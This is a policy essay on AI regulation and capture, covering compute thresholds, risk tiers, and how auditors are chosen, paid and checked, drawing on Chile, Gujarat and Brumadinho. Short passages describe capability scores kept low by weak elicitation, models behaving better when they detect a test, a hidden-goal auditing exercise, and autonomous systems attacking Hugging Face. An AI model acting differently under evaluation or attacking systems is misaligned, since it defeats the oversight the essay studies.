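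There is a good argument for limiting the length of comments. Wagner proposes page limits like those that courts impose on lawyers. A trade association told Coglianese that its comments on one set of rules had filled about a foot and a half of shelf. It cut its case to 100 pages for the appeal court, and admitted that many of the issues it had dropped were just "whining". The serious objection is that a limit may silence ordinary people, who have a voice in American rulemaking only through mass campaigns, as Devin Judge-Lord argues in *Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking*. But a limit on pages per organisation would hardly affect them. Of the comments that the University of Washington researchers removed for being under two pages, 80 per cent came from individuals. References and raw data should not count toward the limit, or it would fall hardest on the universities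 and civil society groups that cite the most evidence. Companies could still divide their material among subsidiaries and trade associations, so the limit would do more to reduce the total volume of comments than to equalise how much each side submits.

None of this prevents a developer's estimate from eliminating an option before anyone has seen it. For that stage, Wagner proposes what she calls "policy in the raw". A small team inside the agency would write a first version from the statute alone, without contact with companies, campaigners, political appointees or even the agency's own lawyers. Outside experts with no stake in the outcome would review it, and the agency would publish it. The agency would then follow the ordinary procedure, but would have to explain any significant departure from the first version.

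Drafting a rule without developers and then inviting their comments suits the definition of an audit better than it suits most rules. What an auditor needs to see depends more on what the law is meant to uncover than on a company's costs, so a team could define it without asking a developer. The team would make some mistakes, and developers would point them out in public comments. The main difficulty is staffing the team. If an authority's few capable evaluators all came from the same two or three companies, they might write the draft one of those companies would have written, even with no outside contact. The team should therefore include people from universities, hospitals or other regulators.

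## Setting the risk tiers

A law's risk tiers determine which companies must be audited, so a developer that fails to weaken the definition of an audit can still try to stay out of the tier that requires one. This is often easier, because a tier may depend on a single number or one entry in a list.

### Five ways to draw the line

Most AI laws sort systems by use, so an authority needs to know what each system does and whom it affects. A bank or an employer decides how to apply the system it has bought, so the developer is often not the best source. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Argentina's bill would make everyone who develops or uses AI register each system's purpose and field, whatever its risk. Colombia's would create a register of high-risk systems only, so officials would not see the systems that companies had wrongly placed in a lower tier. A vendor can also stay just outside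 a use-based tier by changing a system's description. For example, a program that ranks job applicants can be described as one that "organises applications" and leaves the final decision to a recruiter. General-purpose chatbots are even harder to classify because they have no declared use until someone gives them a task, such as picking the best five of forty CVs.

A tier can also depend on the computing power used in training. Training consists of additions and multiplications, and counting these operations gives a rough idea of a model's scale before anyone has tested it. The developer has the training logs, and a cloud company that rented out the chips could estimate the total. A developer can stay under a threshold of 10²⁶ operations by stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁵, by training a small model on the answers of a large one, or by keeping training short and letting the model compute for longer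 each time it answers. California makes the threshold harder to avoid by counting later fine-tuning toward the total.

Measured capability is closer to what legislators worry about, but developers design and run most of the tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one test in which novices attempt the steps of a simulated biological attack with and without a model's help. Some developers have published the levels of capability they would consider intolerable without safeguards, so the same company may choose the test, run it and set the threshold. A company can keep a model's score below the threshold by testing before the last stage of training or by making little effort to draw out what the model can do.

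A company can limit what even an evaluator with unusual access publishes. The research group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. An authority could order a developer to hand over such evidence, but its published reasons for classifying a model might omit it too.

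A single capability score would look more objective, but its makers would still have to choose which benchmarks to include and how much weight to give each. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale by combining their results on 38 benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 2.65, o3 and Grok 4 scored 2.51, and o4-mini scored 2.47. A line at 2.5 would have left out o4-mini by 0.03, which is roughly three weeks of progress at the pace they measured. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. Anthropic would therefore gain from a scale that gave more weight to images, and Google from one that gave more weight to code, because a lower score could keep their models out of a stricter tier. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves also doubles its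 weight.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but notes that the measure does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay within the limit while putting its effort into the second stage.

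Revenue is the easiest of these measures to check, because accountants and tax offices already check it. It shows which companies can afford an audit, but is a poor guide to how dangerous their models are. A revenue test would miss a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet on sale. It might also miss a subsidiary that trains models for its parent to sell, unless the law counts the whole group's revenue. California's heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations and, with their affiliates, take in more than $500 million a year, so a company escapes them by staying under either figure. South Korea's test is much harder to avoid, because a foreign company must appoint a local representative if it passes any one of three thresholds: global sales of 1 trillion won, Korean sales of AI services of 10 billion won, or a million daily users in the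 country.

An authority can also name the companies itself instead of using a formula. American officials did this after the 2008 financial crisis with firms whose failure could endanger the economy. They needed extensive information on each firm, most of it supplied by the firm. There was no numerical threshold a firm could stay under to avoid designation, so MetLife, an insurer, sued, and a judge struck down its designation in 2016. GE Capital sold most of its business, and the officials removed its designation the same year. Designation also gives a hostile government a way to single out one company, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

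The EU combines a computing threshold with case-by-case decisions for general-purpose AI. Its AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but a developer above the line can argue that its model does not, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. This covers more cases than a threshold alone, but it also means that the regulator negotiates each exception with the developer.

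### How a computing threshold ages

Suppose a legislature sets a statute's threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because models of that size have begun to show some dangerous skill. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could reproduce the skill a year later with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the statute would not apply.

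This figure depends on the assumption that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The slope averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. Frontier models improved by a further 0.297 a year that extra compute did not explain. That is equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

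The slope is based on twelve models, so the estimate is rough. The newest Llama family alone would give a rate of about 20, and the middle family alone would give 4. The plausible range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Tracking the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones gives 9. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses an older estimate of two to six. The table shows how many operations a developer would need to match a capability that once took 10²⁶.

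| Years after the law | If needs halve each year | If they fall sixfold | If they fall ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²³ |

A threshold becomes ten times too high in about fifteen months at the sixfold rate, and in a little over three years at the slowest rate in the table.

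California's governor signed SB 53, which sets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, in September 2025. Fourteen months later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used fewer operations than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that a 10²⁶ threshold on its own could miss capable models. A regulator relying on public estimates would have misclassified some Claude models.

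The news also matters for any plan to slow AI by monitoring large chip clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for proposed international agreements of this kind. A commenter replied that the word "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more.

A fixed compute threshold also goes wrong in the other direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A scale that only the leading companies could afford a few years ago therefore comes within reach of many others. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 and still beat it on many tests. The same threshold can therefore miss an efficient company's best model and catch a less efficient company's ordinary one.

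The obvious repair is to let an authority move the threshold, and this autumn's argument in Washington gives some idea of the lobbying that would follow. Anthropic supported SB 53 with 10²⁶ as a starting point, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. It also drafted a federal bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, who said that policymakers had wanted to see its proposals as a bill and that it had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, thought the terms were bad and that offering them as a template was a bad sign.

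David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the bill from the opposite side, saying it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In November he added that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is about 100 times below the leading models and that compliance costs could favour the richest laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

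McCandlish answers that the lower line may bind Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and more Claude models would fall within the rules. Both men could be right, since a line at 10²⁵ would bring in models that Anthropic now releases outside the tier and also impose costs on start-ups that might become its rivals. As with the cotton-dust standard, those costs don't prove capture.

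The more serious problem is that Anthropic was arguing over where to set the threshold when only it knew how many of its models fell on each side. To its credit, it recommended the lower figure six months before it published that information. But a company that preferred the higher figure could have kept the information to itself, and officials would have had no way to tell.

The case for leaving the number in the statute is that a company has to win a public vote to change it, and developers can plan around it. Stability also has some value beyond one state, because other jurisdictions often adopt similar numbers. New York and South Korea use 10²⁶ too, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements its law to affect AI governance around the world. But capable models leave the tier each year without any lobbying. An efficient developer gains as much from the legislature's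 inaction as from a successful lobbying campaign, and the legislature never has to defend the result.

A formula that lowers the threshold every year would remove the need for new decisions, but nobody knows the right rate. If the law cut the threshold sixfold each year while efficiency only doubled, after three years it would be about 27 times too low and would cover models nobody was worried about. It seems better to let the authority set the threshold within a range fixed by law, require a review every year, and make the threshold harder to raise than to lower. Chile already regulates a number in roughly this way.

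### Chile's two studies

Chileans pay for local power lines through a charge that the government sets every four years. As with telephone prices, officials base the charge on what a hypothetical efficient company would spend in a similar area, plus a return on capital. Chile has used this method for electricity since 1982. As with AI thresholds, the regulator sets a number that the firms must follow, and the firms hold most of the data used to set it.

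For almost 40 years, the regulator and the companies each produced a cost study, and the result was a weighted average of the two. The regulator, the National Energy Commission, confirmed in written answers to the news site CIPER that its own study counted for two-thirds and the companies' for one-third (CNE, 2025). If the regulator's study came to 100 and the companies' to 160, the result was 120. If the companies raised their figure from 160 to 190, the result rose from 120 to 130, whether or not the extra cost was real.

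The rule also gave the regulator a reason to understate its figure. Suppose it believed the true cost was 120 and expected the companies to claim 160. It would have to publish 100 for the rule to produce 120. If the companies claimed 190, it would have to publish 85. Each side could defend its distortion by pointing to the other's.

The companies do seem to have timed their costs. *Cost Reductions, Cost Padding, and Stock Market Prices* (Di Tella and Dyck, 2008) found that distributors' reported costs fell relative to revenue after Chile introduced the system. But the savings partly reversed every four years, around the time of the reviews, which Di Tella and Dyck suggest may have been strategic.

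By 2019 the energy ministry wanted to abandon the weights. In *Ley corta de distribución* (2019), a presentation on the reform, the ministry charted the two sides' values by area and tariff round and concluded that the weighting created divergent incentives. It also objected that outsiders could neither observe the method nor take part, and that the results might not reflect efficient costs. The politics of the reform had more to do with electricity bills. *Acerca de la rentabilidad de empresas eléctricas* (2019), a note by the conservative think tank Fundación Jaime Guzmán, traces the legislation to public anger over the cost of smart meters.

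The reform, Law 21.194 of December 2019, also changed the companies' return on capital. The old law had fixed it at 10 per cent before tax, at a time when finance was harder to obtain. The regulator now recalculates it for each round, but the law keeps it between 6 and 8 per cent after tax. Members of the lower house had proposed a ceiling of 9 per cent, which the government lowered to 8. The ministry expected the change to cut a typical bill by about 3 per cent and save customers 400 billion pesos over four years. So the regulator can update the figure, but lobbying can move it by only two points. An AI law could similarly let an authority set the computing threshold anywhere between, say, 10²⁴ and 10²⁶.

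A single cost study has replaced the two rival ones. An outside consultant conducts it under the supervision of a committee of eight people from the public and private sectors, and the regulator then writes its own report. Companies that disagree can take each point to the Panel of Experts, a standing body for electricity disputes whose members the competition tribunal appoints. The panel must choose either the company's position or the regulator's.

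Under this rule, a company can lose by exaggerating too much. Suppose the regulator puts a cost at 110 and the panel privately thinks 120 is right. A company that claims 125 wins because its figure is closer to the panel's, but one that claims 160 loses and has to accept 110. Under the old average, a higher claim always helped the company.

In the largest dispute of the first round, some companies argued for a new way of designing the hypothetical company. In CNE (2025), another reply to CIPER, the regulator called this technically wrong and estimated that it would have given distributors about US$1 billion in excess revenue over 2020–24. The regulator's position prevailed. Under the old weights, if the companies had used the same idea in their study, about a third of that money would have gone into the tariff without anyone ruling on the argument.

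But the new procedure is slow. The consultant's study was supposed to take 100 days from August 2020. Distributors on the committee kept disagreeing with the study, and the committee needed 33 meetings and six drafts to reach a split vote in May 2022, with the representatives of the three largest distributors opposed. About 900 comments followed, and then about 120 disputes for the panel. Two of the panel's rulings, Panel de Expertos' *Dictámenes N°4 y N°5-2023* (2023), fill a 91-page document. The new charges took effect in June 2024, three and a half years late, and on average they differed only marginally from the old ones after inflation.

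The regulator, which has an interest in this account, blames the delay on the companies' objections, an increase in the number of cost areas from 6 to 12, and the previous administration. The distributors' association, Empresas Eléctricas A.G., replied in its *Declaración pública* (2025) that the regulator had run the process, in public and under the law, and that comments and the panel were part of it. The next round, for 2024–28, is also late. In January 2026 CNE (2026) approved only the second version of a preliminary report, and in July the think tank Libertad y Desarrollo (2026) complained of the decree's persistent delay.

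Chile softens the effect of delay by settling the difference with companies and customers afterwards. An AI authority couldn't do that, because nobody can undo the effects of a model that has been on the market for three years. If it adopted the panel, it should also adopt a default, as in American environmental law, so that its proposed threshold would apply while disputes continued.

An arbitrator also can't correct bad data. When the regulator had the companies' figures for Chile's long-distance transmission lines checked, almost all the material lacked sufficient backing, according to the regional outlet TVR. Auditors of a power line can at least count the pylons, but to check the figures behind an AI threshold, the authority would need a legal right to the training logs, and preferably the cloud companies' records to compare them with.

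### Lists and numbers that officials write

Peru, South Korea and the EU have each let officials set part of their risk tiers. Peru's 2023 law requires safeguards in proportion to risk but includes little else about tiers. The government listed the high-risk uses in a regulation it approved in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft list covered biometric identification, the security of critical infrastructure, school admissions and employment decisions, and the authority could reassess the classification later. Employment remained in the final system, where using AI to recruit or dismiss workers is high-risk and requires human oversight, record-keeping and algorithmic transparency, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.

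Fernández de Córdova, Forero and colleagues (2025), in *Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam*, praise Peru's regulation for taking some first steps toward balancing control and innovation. They work for Niubox, a consultancy that wants less regulatory risk for business. Digital-rights groups, by contrast, thought civil society had no effective role in the process. This split is consistent with capture, but also with a compromise that business happened to like.

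The practical danger in Peru may be neglect. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues warn that low institutional capacity and a shortage of technical staff could turn the region's AI rules into symbolic declarations. Peru has had a draft national AI strategy since 2021 but had not formally adopted it when they wrote. The power to reassess the list helps only if someone uses it, and a company whose product is missing from the list has no reason to ask the authority for a review.

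South Korea's AI Basic Act left the computing threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ operations and adds further conditions. The figure was already in the draft that the science ministry published in autumn 2025. When the law took effect in January 2026, the ministry reportedly said that no model yet met the test. Companies, especially start-ups, had complained that they weren't ready, and the ministry promised at least a year without fines. Industry pressure seems to have changed enforcement more than the threshold. Enforcement is a sensible target for lobbying because a promise not to fine anyone needs no amendment to the decree.

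The EU's list of high-risk uses changed between the draft and the final text. In the Commission's 2021 proposal, any system intended for a listed use, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit, was automatically high-risk. Technology trade associations objected that this would catch trivial software. In 2022 the member states added an exception for systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The European Parliament's 2023 version let companies claim that their system posed no significant risk, but they had to notify an authority, which would have three months to object.

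More than a hundred civil society groups asked the negotiators in September 2023 to go back to the original rule. The negotiators did not, and the final text also dropped the Parliament's check. It lets a provider exempt its own system from the high-risk tier by claiming, for example, that the system performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider must still enter the system in a public register. Systems that profile people always count as high-risk.

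The text moved toward what industry wanted, and the drafts and industry's requests are both on record. To call this capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, one would still have to show that the public lost by it. A program that only converts CVs into a common format does little harm, and treating it like one that rejects applicants would waste an inspector's time. Whether the public lost depends largely on how many vendors claim the exemption for programs that do more than they admit, and the register would be the natural place to check. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to drop the requirement to register exempted systems, as part of the package that would postpone the high-risk duties.

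The Act also required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk, but the Commission missed the date. Officials will use the guidelines to say whether a tool that only sorts CVs into three piles has "materially influenced" a hiring decision, and the answer matters more to the makers of such tools than most amendments to the Act. Until then, each vendor applies its own reading, and an authority that later adopts a stricter one will have to tell companies that have already built and sold their products that their reading was wrong.

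## Choosing, paying and checking the auditors

The obligations of a developer in the top risk tier depend on how the authority defines an audit. A statute that requires an "audit" without defining it leaves at least eight decisions open, and a company that gets the outcome it wants on one or two of them can often comply with the others easily.

The authority has to decide what an audit covers. It could cover only one model on the day of its release, or also the models a company uses internally, its security and how its managers decide whether to go ahead. Auditors could be limited to the public version of a chatbot, or they could also see training records and internal messages and interview staff in private. The standard matters just as much, because an auditor who only checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework will pass a company that promised very little.

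Someone also has to select the auditor and pay the fee. A developer that does both can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, and a low fee pays for little testing, even by an honest firm. The report might go to the developer, the authority or the public, in full or redacted. Somebody should check the auditor's work. The law also has to determine who is liable if an auditor approves a model that later causes serious harm. Auditors who face no liability can be careless without penalty, but unlimited liability may lead them to refuse to audit the most capable models.

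American states have begun to face these choices. In July 2026 Illinois became the first to require annual independent audits of leading developers' safety practices, and Connecticut has created a pilot programme in which state-approved bodies assess AI systems, according to Wilf-Townsend. The best evidence on how such choices affect auditors' honesty comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

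Since 1996, an order of Gujarat's High Court has required the state's more polluting plants to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the plant and to the state's pollution control board. The scheme was strict on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike off firms that filed false reports.

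In practice, plants shopped for cheap, favourable reports. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all their samples. Manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the scheme because the board never used the reports. In 2010 the court kept the scheme and ordered the board to act on the reports, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

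Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and chose 233 of them at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.

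In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's and divided the result by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings. They averaged these figures separately for water and for air, then averaged the two. A score of 0 meant that the readings agreed on average, and −0.3 meant that the auditor's were on average 0.3 standard deviations too low. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

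The other 240 plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured emissions at a sample of these plants, without the auditors knowing that this could happen.

| Result | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
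| Dust readings that the colleges found in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average gap between the auditor's and the college's reading, in standard deviations | −0.30 | about −0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7 per cent of dust readings as over the limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent over it. The auditors' readings bunched just under the limit, but the colleges' measurements showed that true emissions did not. This rules out the possibilities that plants were cleaning up only as much as they had to, or that industry had persuaded the regulator to set the limit just above what plants already emitted, which would be capture.

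In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned them to than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from the experiment attracting firms that were more honest. The new system did not end false reporting, since auditors still reported far more dust readings just under the limit than there should have been.

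Plants under the new system also polluted less, with emissions on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants probably responded most because they had the most to fear from accurate reports. Plants that exceeded the limit more than tenfold received a closure warning or lost their power or water in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with under 10 per cent for plants up to 1.5 times over.

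The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. The four changes were also introduced together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of 2010, when accuracy began to affect pay, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They also warned that over a longer period the colleges might collude with the auditors they checked.

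The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 but introduced them only in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. The board took this long even though it had helped to run the experiment.

### What would carry over to AI

Assigning auditors by lottery would be easy to copy, and it would prevent both companies and ministers from choosing an auditor who suits them. If officials chose the auditor, a government could send a hostile one to a developer it disliked, as the US government might well have done during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

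Random assignment would be harder in AI, which has perhaps half a dozen leading developers and not many more capable evaluators, while Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. Some evaluators would have to withdraw because of past work or friendships, which might leave only one to choose from. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That would suit AI, but it would also give the two sides more time to grow close.

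Central payment is affordable. If an audit takes six specialists four months, it uses two specialist-years of work. Auditing six developers would then take 12 specialist-years and cost R$7.2 million, at the R$600,000 a year per specialist in the earlier example of a levy-funded authority. Having a second team repeat a fifth of the work would add R$1.4 million. Even if private evaluators cost three times as much, the total would be about R$26 million, a little over a fifth of that authority's budget.

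Rechecking the results is harder, because no instrument measures a model's danger the way a probe in a chimney measures dust. A second team can still check some of an AI auditor's findings, such as whether a developer ran the tests it listed, whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and whether the training logs match the declared computing power. But two honest teams may disagree about whether the model is safe to release, and an accuracy bonus for that judgment would mainly reward auditors for guessing what the second team would think.

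An authority could get around part of this by planting a fault. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor occasionally changes something in secret to see whether the monitor reports it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to it failed. An authority could use such models to test auditors before accrediting them and to find out, without asking a developer, how much access an audit needs. Success on a planted fault doesn't prove that an auditor would find a natural one, but repeated failure would be informative.

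In both industries, performance may also be better during an audit than at other times. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day of the visit. An AI model may behave better when it detects a test, without its developer intending this.

Gujarat's audit reports mattered because the board was willing to cut off a plant's electricity. An AI authority that gets accurate audits but cannot stop a release might have little effect on what developers do.

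### The certificate at Brumadinho

Brazil's mining companies also chose and paid the firms that certified their dams. On 25 January 2019 a dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho, in the state of Minas Gerais, killing 270 people. The dam held waste from an iron mine and had received no new waste since 2016. Vale had hired the Brazilian arm of Tüv Süd, a German certification firm, which declared the dam stable in June 2018 and again that September.

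The engineers disagreed about how large a safety margin the dam needed against liquefaction, in which waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. They express this margin as a safety factor, the dam's strength divided by the load on it, so a dam fails at 1.0. In 2017 another consultancy, Potamos, calculated 1.06 and thought the minimum should be 1.3. The next year Tüv Süd calculated 1.09, accepted 1.05 as the minimum and signed. The two firms' results were almost the same, and the dam passed because the auditor could choose the minimum.

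Investigators later found an email in which a Tüv Süd engineer predicted that the dam would fail the test and that Vale would press the firm to sign anyway. In 2020 state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, 11 from Vale and five from Tüv Süd, and alleged that the firm had signed to keep its work from Vale and win more. Both companies reject the criminal charges.

The regulator was in no position to notice. The National Mining Agency (ANM) had opened seven weeks before the collapse with the staff of the department it replaced. It had about 35 inspectors for some 790 dams that held mining waste. Its database listed the Brumadinho dam as low risk, based on data that Vale had entered. In its technical report of November 2019, the agency wrote that Vale had not told it about problems with the dam's drains in June 2018 or about abnormal pressure readings shortly before the collapse, and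 that it could have ordered emergency measures if it had known. The agency had a reason to stress what it had not been told. But its oversight could fail without capture, because it depended on Vale's data and Vale's auditor.

In February 2019 the agency banned dams of this type, which builders raise in steps on top of the waste, and ordered owners to dismantle the existing ones. It also set 1.3 as the minimum safety factor for liquefaction, so auditors could no longer choose their own minimum. Minas Gerais passed a law requiring dam auditors to hold state accreditation, and a 2020 federal law raised the maximum fine to R$1 billion. Mining companies still hire and pay the auditors.

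Auditors nevertheless became much stricter. By the next deadline, at the end of March 2019, owners had failed to produce a valid stability declaration for 56 dams, and the agency barred those dams from operating. Tighter rules account for some of this. But police had also arrested two Tüv Süd engineers within days of the collapse, and the threat of personal liability seems to have made other auditors more careful about signing, even though the client still paid them. Some engineers may also have refused to certify sound dams.

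Staffing did not keep up with the rules. In 2023 the agency had fewer than 700 of the 2,121 staff the law provides for. It is entitled to 7 per cent of the country's mining royalties, but the treasury has released only a fraction of that money, as it has with the electricity agency's fees.

The comparison with AI holds best for the pass mark. If nobody has defined failure, even an honest, well-paid auditor can't tell a developer that it failed, and developers will prefer the auditor with the most lenient definition. An AI authority should therefore set the pass mark itself wherever it can.

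### A proposal for accrediting AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for AI audits. Private auditors with secure access to non-public information would check developers' safety claims and compare developers' practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

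The plan sorts audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, the near-term goal for the leading companies, they see more non-public information and take less on trust. At the top level they could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues write that neither of the two highest levels is feasible yet. An engineering college in Gujarat could expose a false dust reading with its own equipment, but an AI developer determined to deceive its auditor might succeed for some years to come.

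They also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, since a company may change a model within days of the audit. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews.

To check the auditors, they propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since 2002, would supervise the programme. The government would have the final say on its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors who acted in good faith and followed established practice would gain some legal protection. Given how liability affected dam certificates in Brazil, that protection should probably not extend to an auditor who signs a certificate that its own evidence contradicts.

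How to pay auditors is the least settled question. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer. In the meantime, they would rely on disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people moving between auditors and industry, and standard terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. Gujarat had several safeguards of this kind, including a limit on how long a firm could audit one plant, but its auditors still filed false reports.

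Other industries have also avoided changing who pays. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market where anyone but the audited company hired the auditor. When the United States reformed company audits in 2002, three former heads of its securities regulator recommended forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress declined. In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit-rating agencies to require payment in advance, which stops a client from withholding the fee after a bad rating but doesn't stop it from hiring a different agency next time.

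Accreditation can also go wrong in the way that Stigler described for occupational licences. The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, non-government evaluators that would be obvious candidates for accreditation. They know the work better than almost anyone, so it would be foolish to leave them out. But if evaluators alone wrote the entry requirements, they could keep out newcomers, and a shortage of auditors would help developers that wanted an excuse to go without one, as the EU's code of practice allows.

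### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, one such evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the attack that OpenAI's autonomous systems made on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A tester who sees only the finished model learns little about those procedures.

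In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. The six-person team works in company offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For an earlier review, METR had relied on written answers, interviews with key employees and internal documents that Anthropic selected.

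METR, however, works under an agreement and lacks the legal powers of bank supervisors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties that close might have to decline the audit. Money is less of a concern, since METR is funded by donations and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic requires evaluators not to hold its shares or depend on it financially. Anthropic's other evaluators include Accenture, a consultancy that also has a business partnership with the company.

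Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. It can remove information from them, and in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it could remove anything not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on the missing evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement where another expert would most have wanted to check it.

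The assessment still revealed more than Anthropic's public statements had. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was only just below two, and that it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. No law required Anthropic to let METR see the private version.

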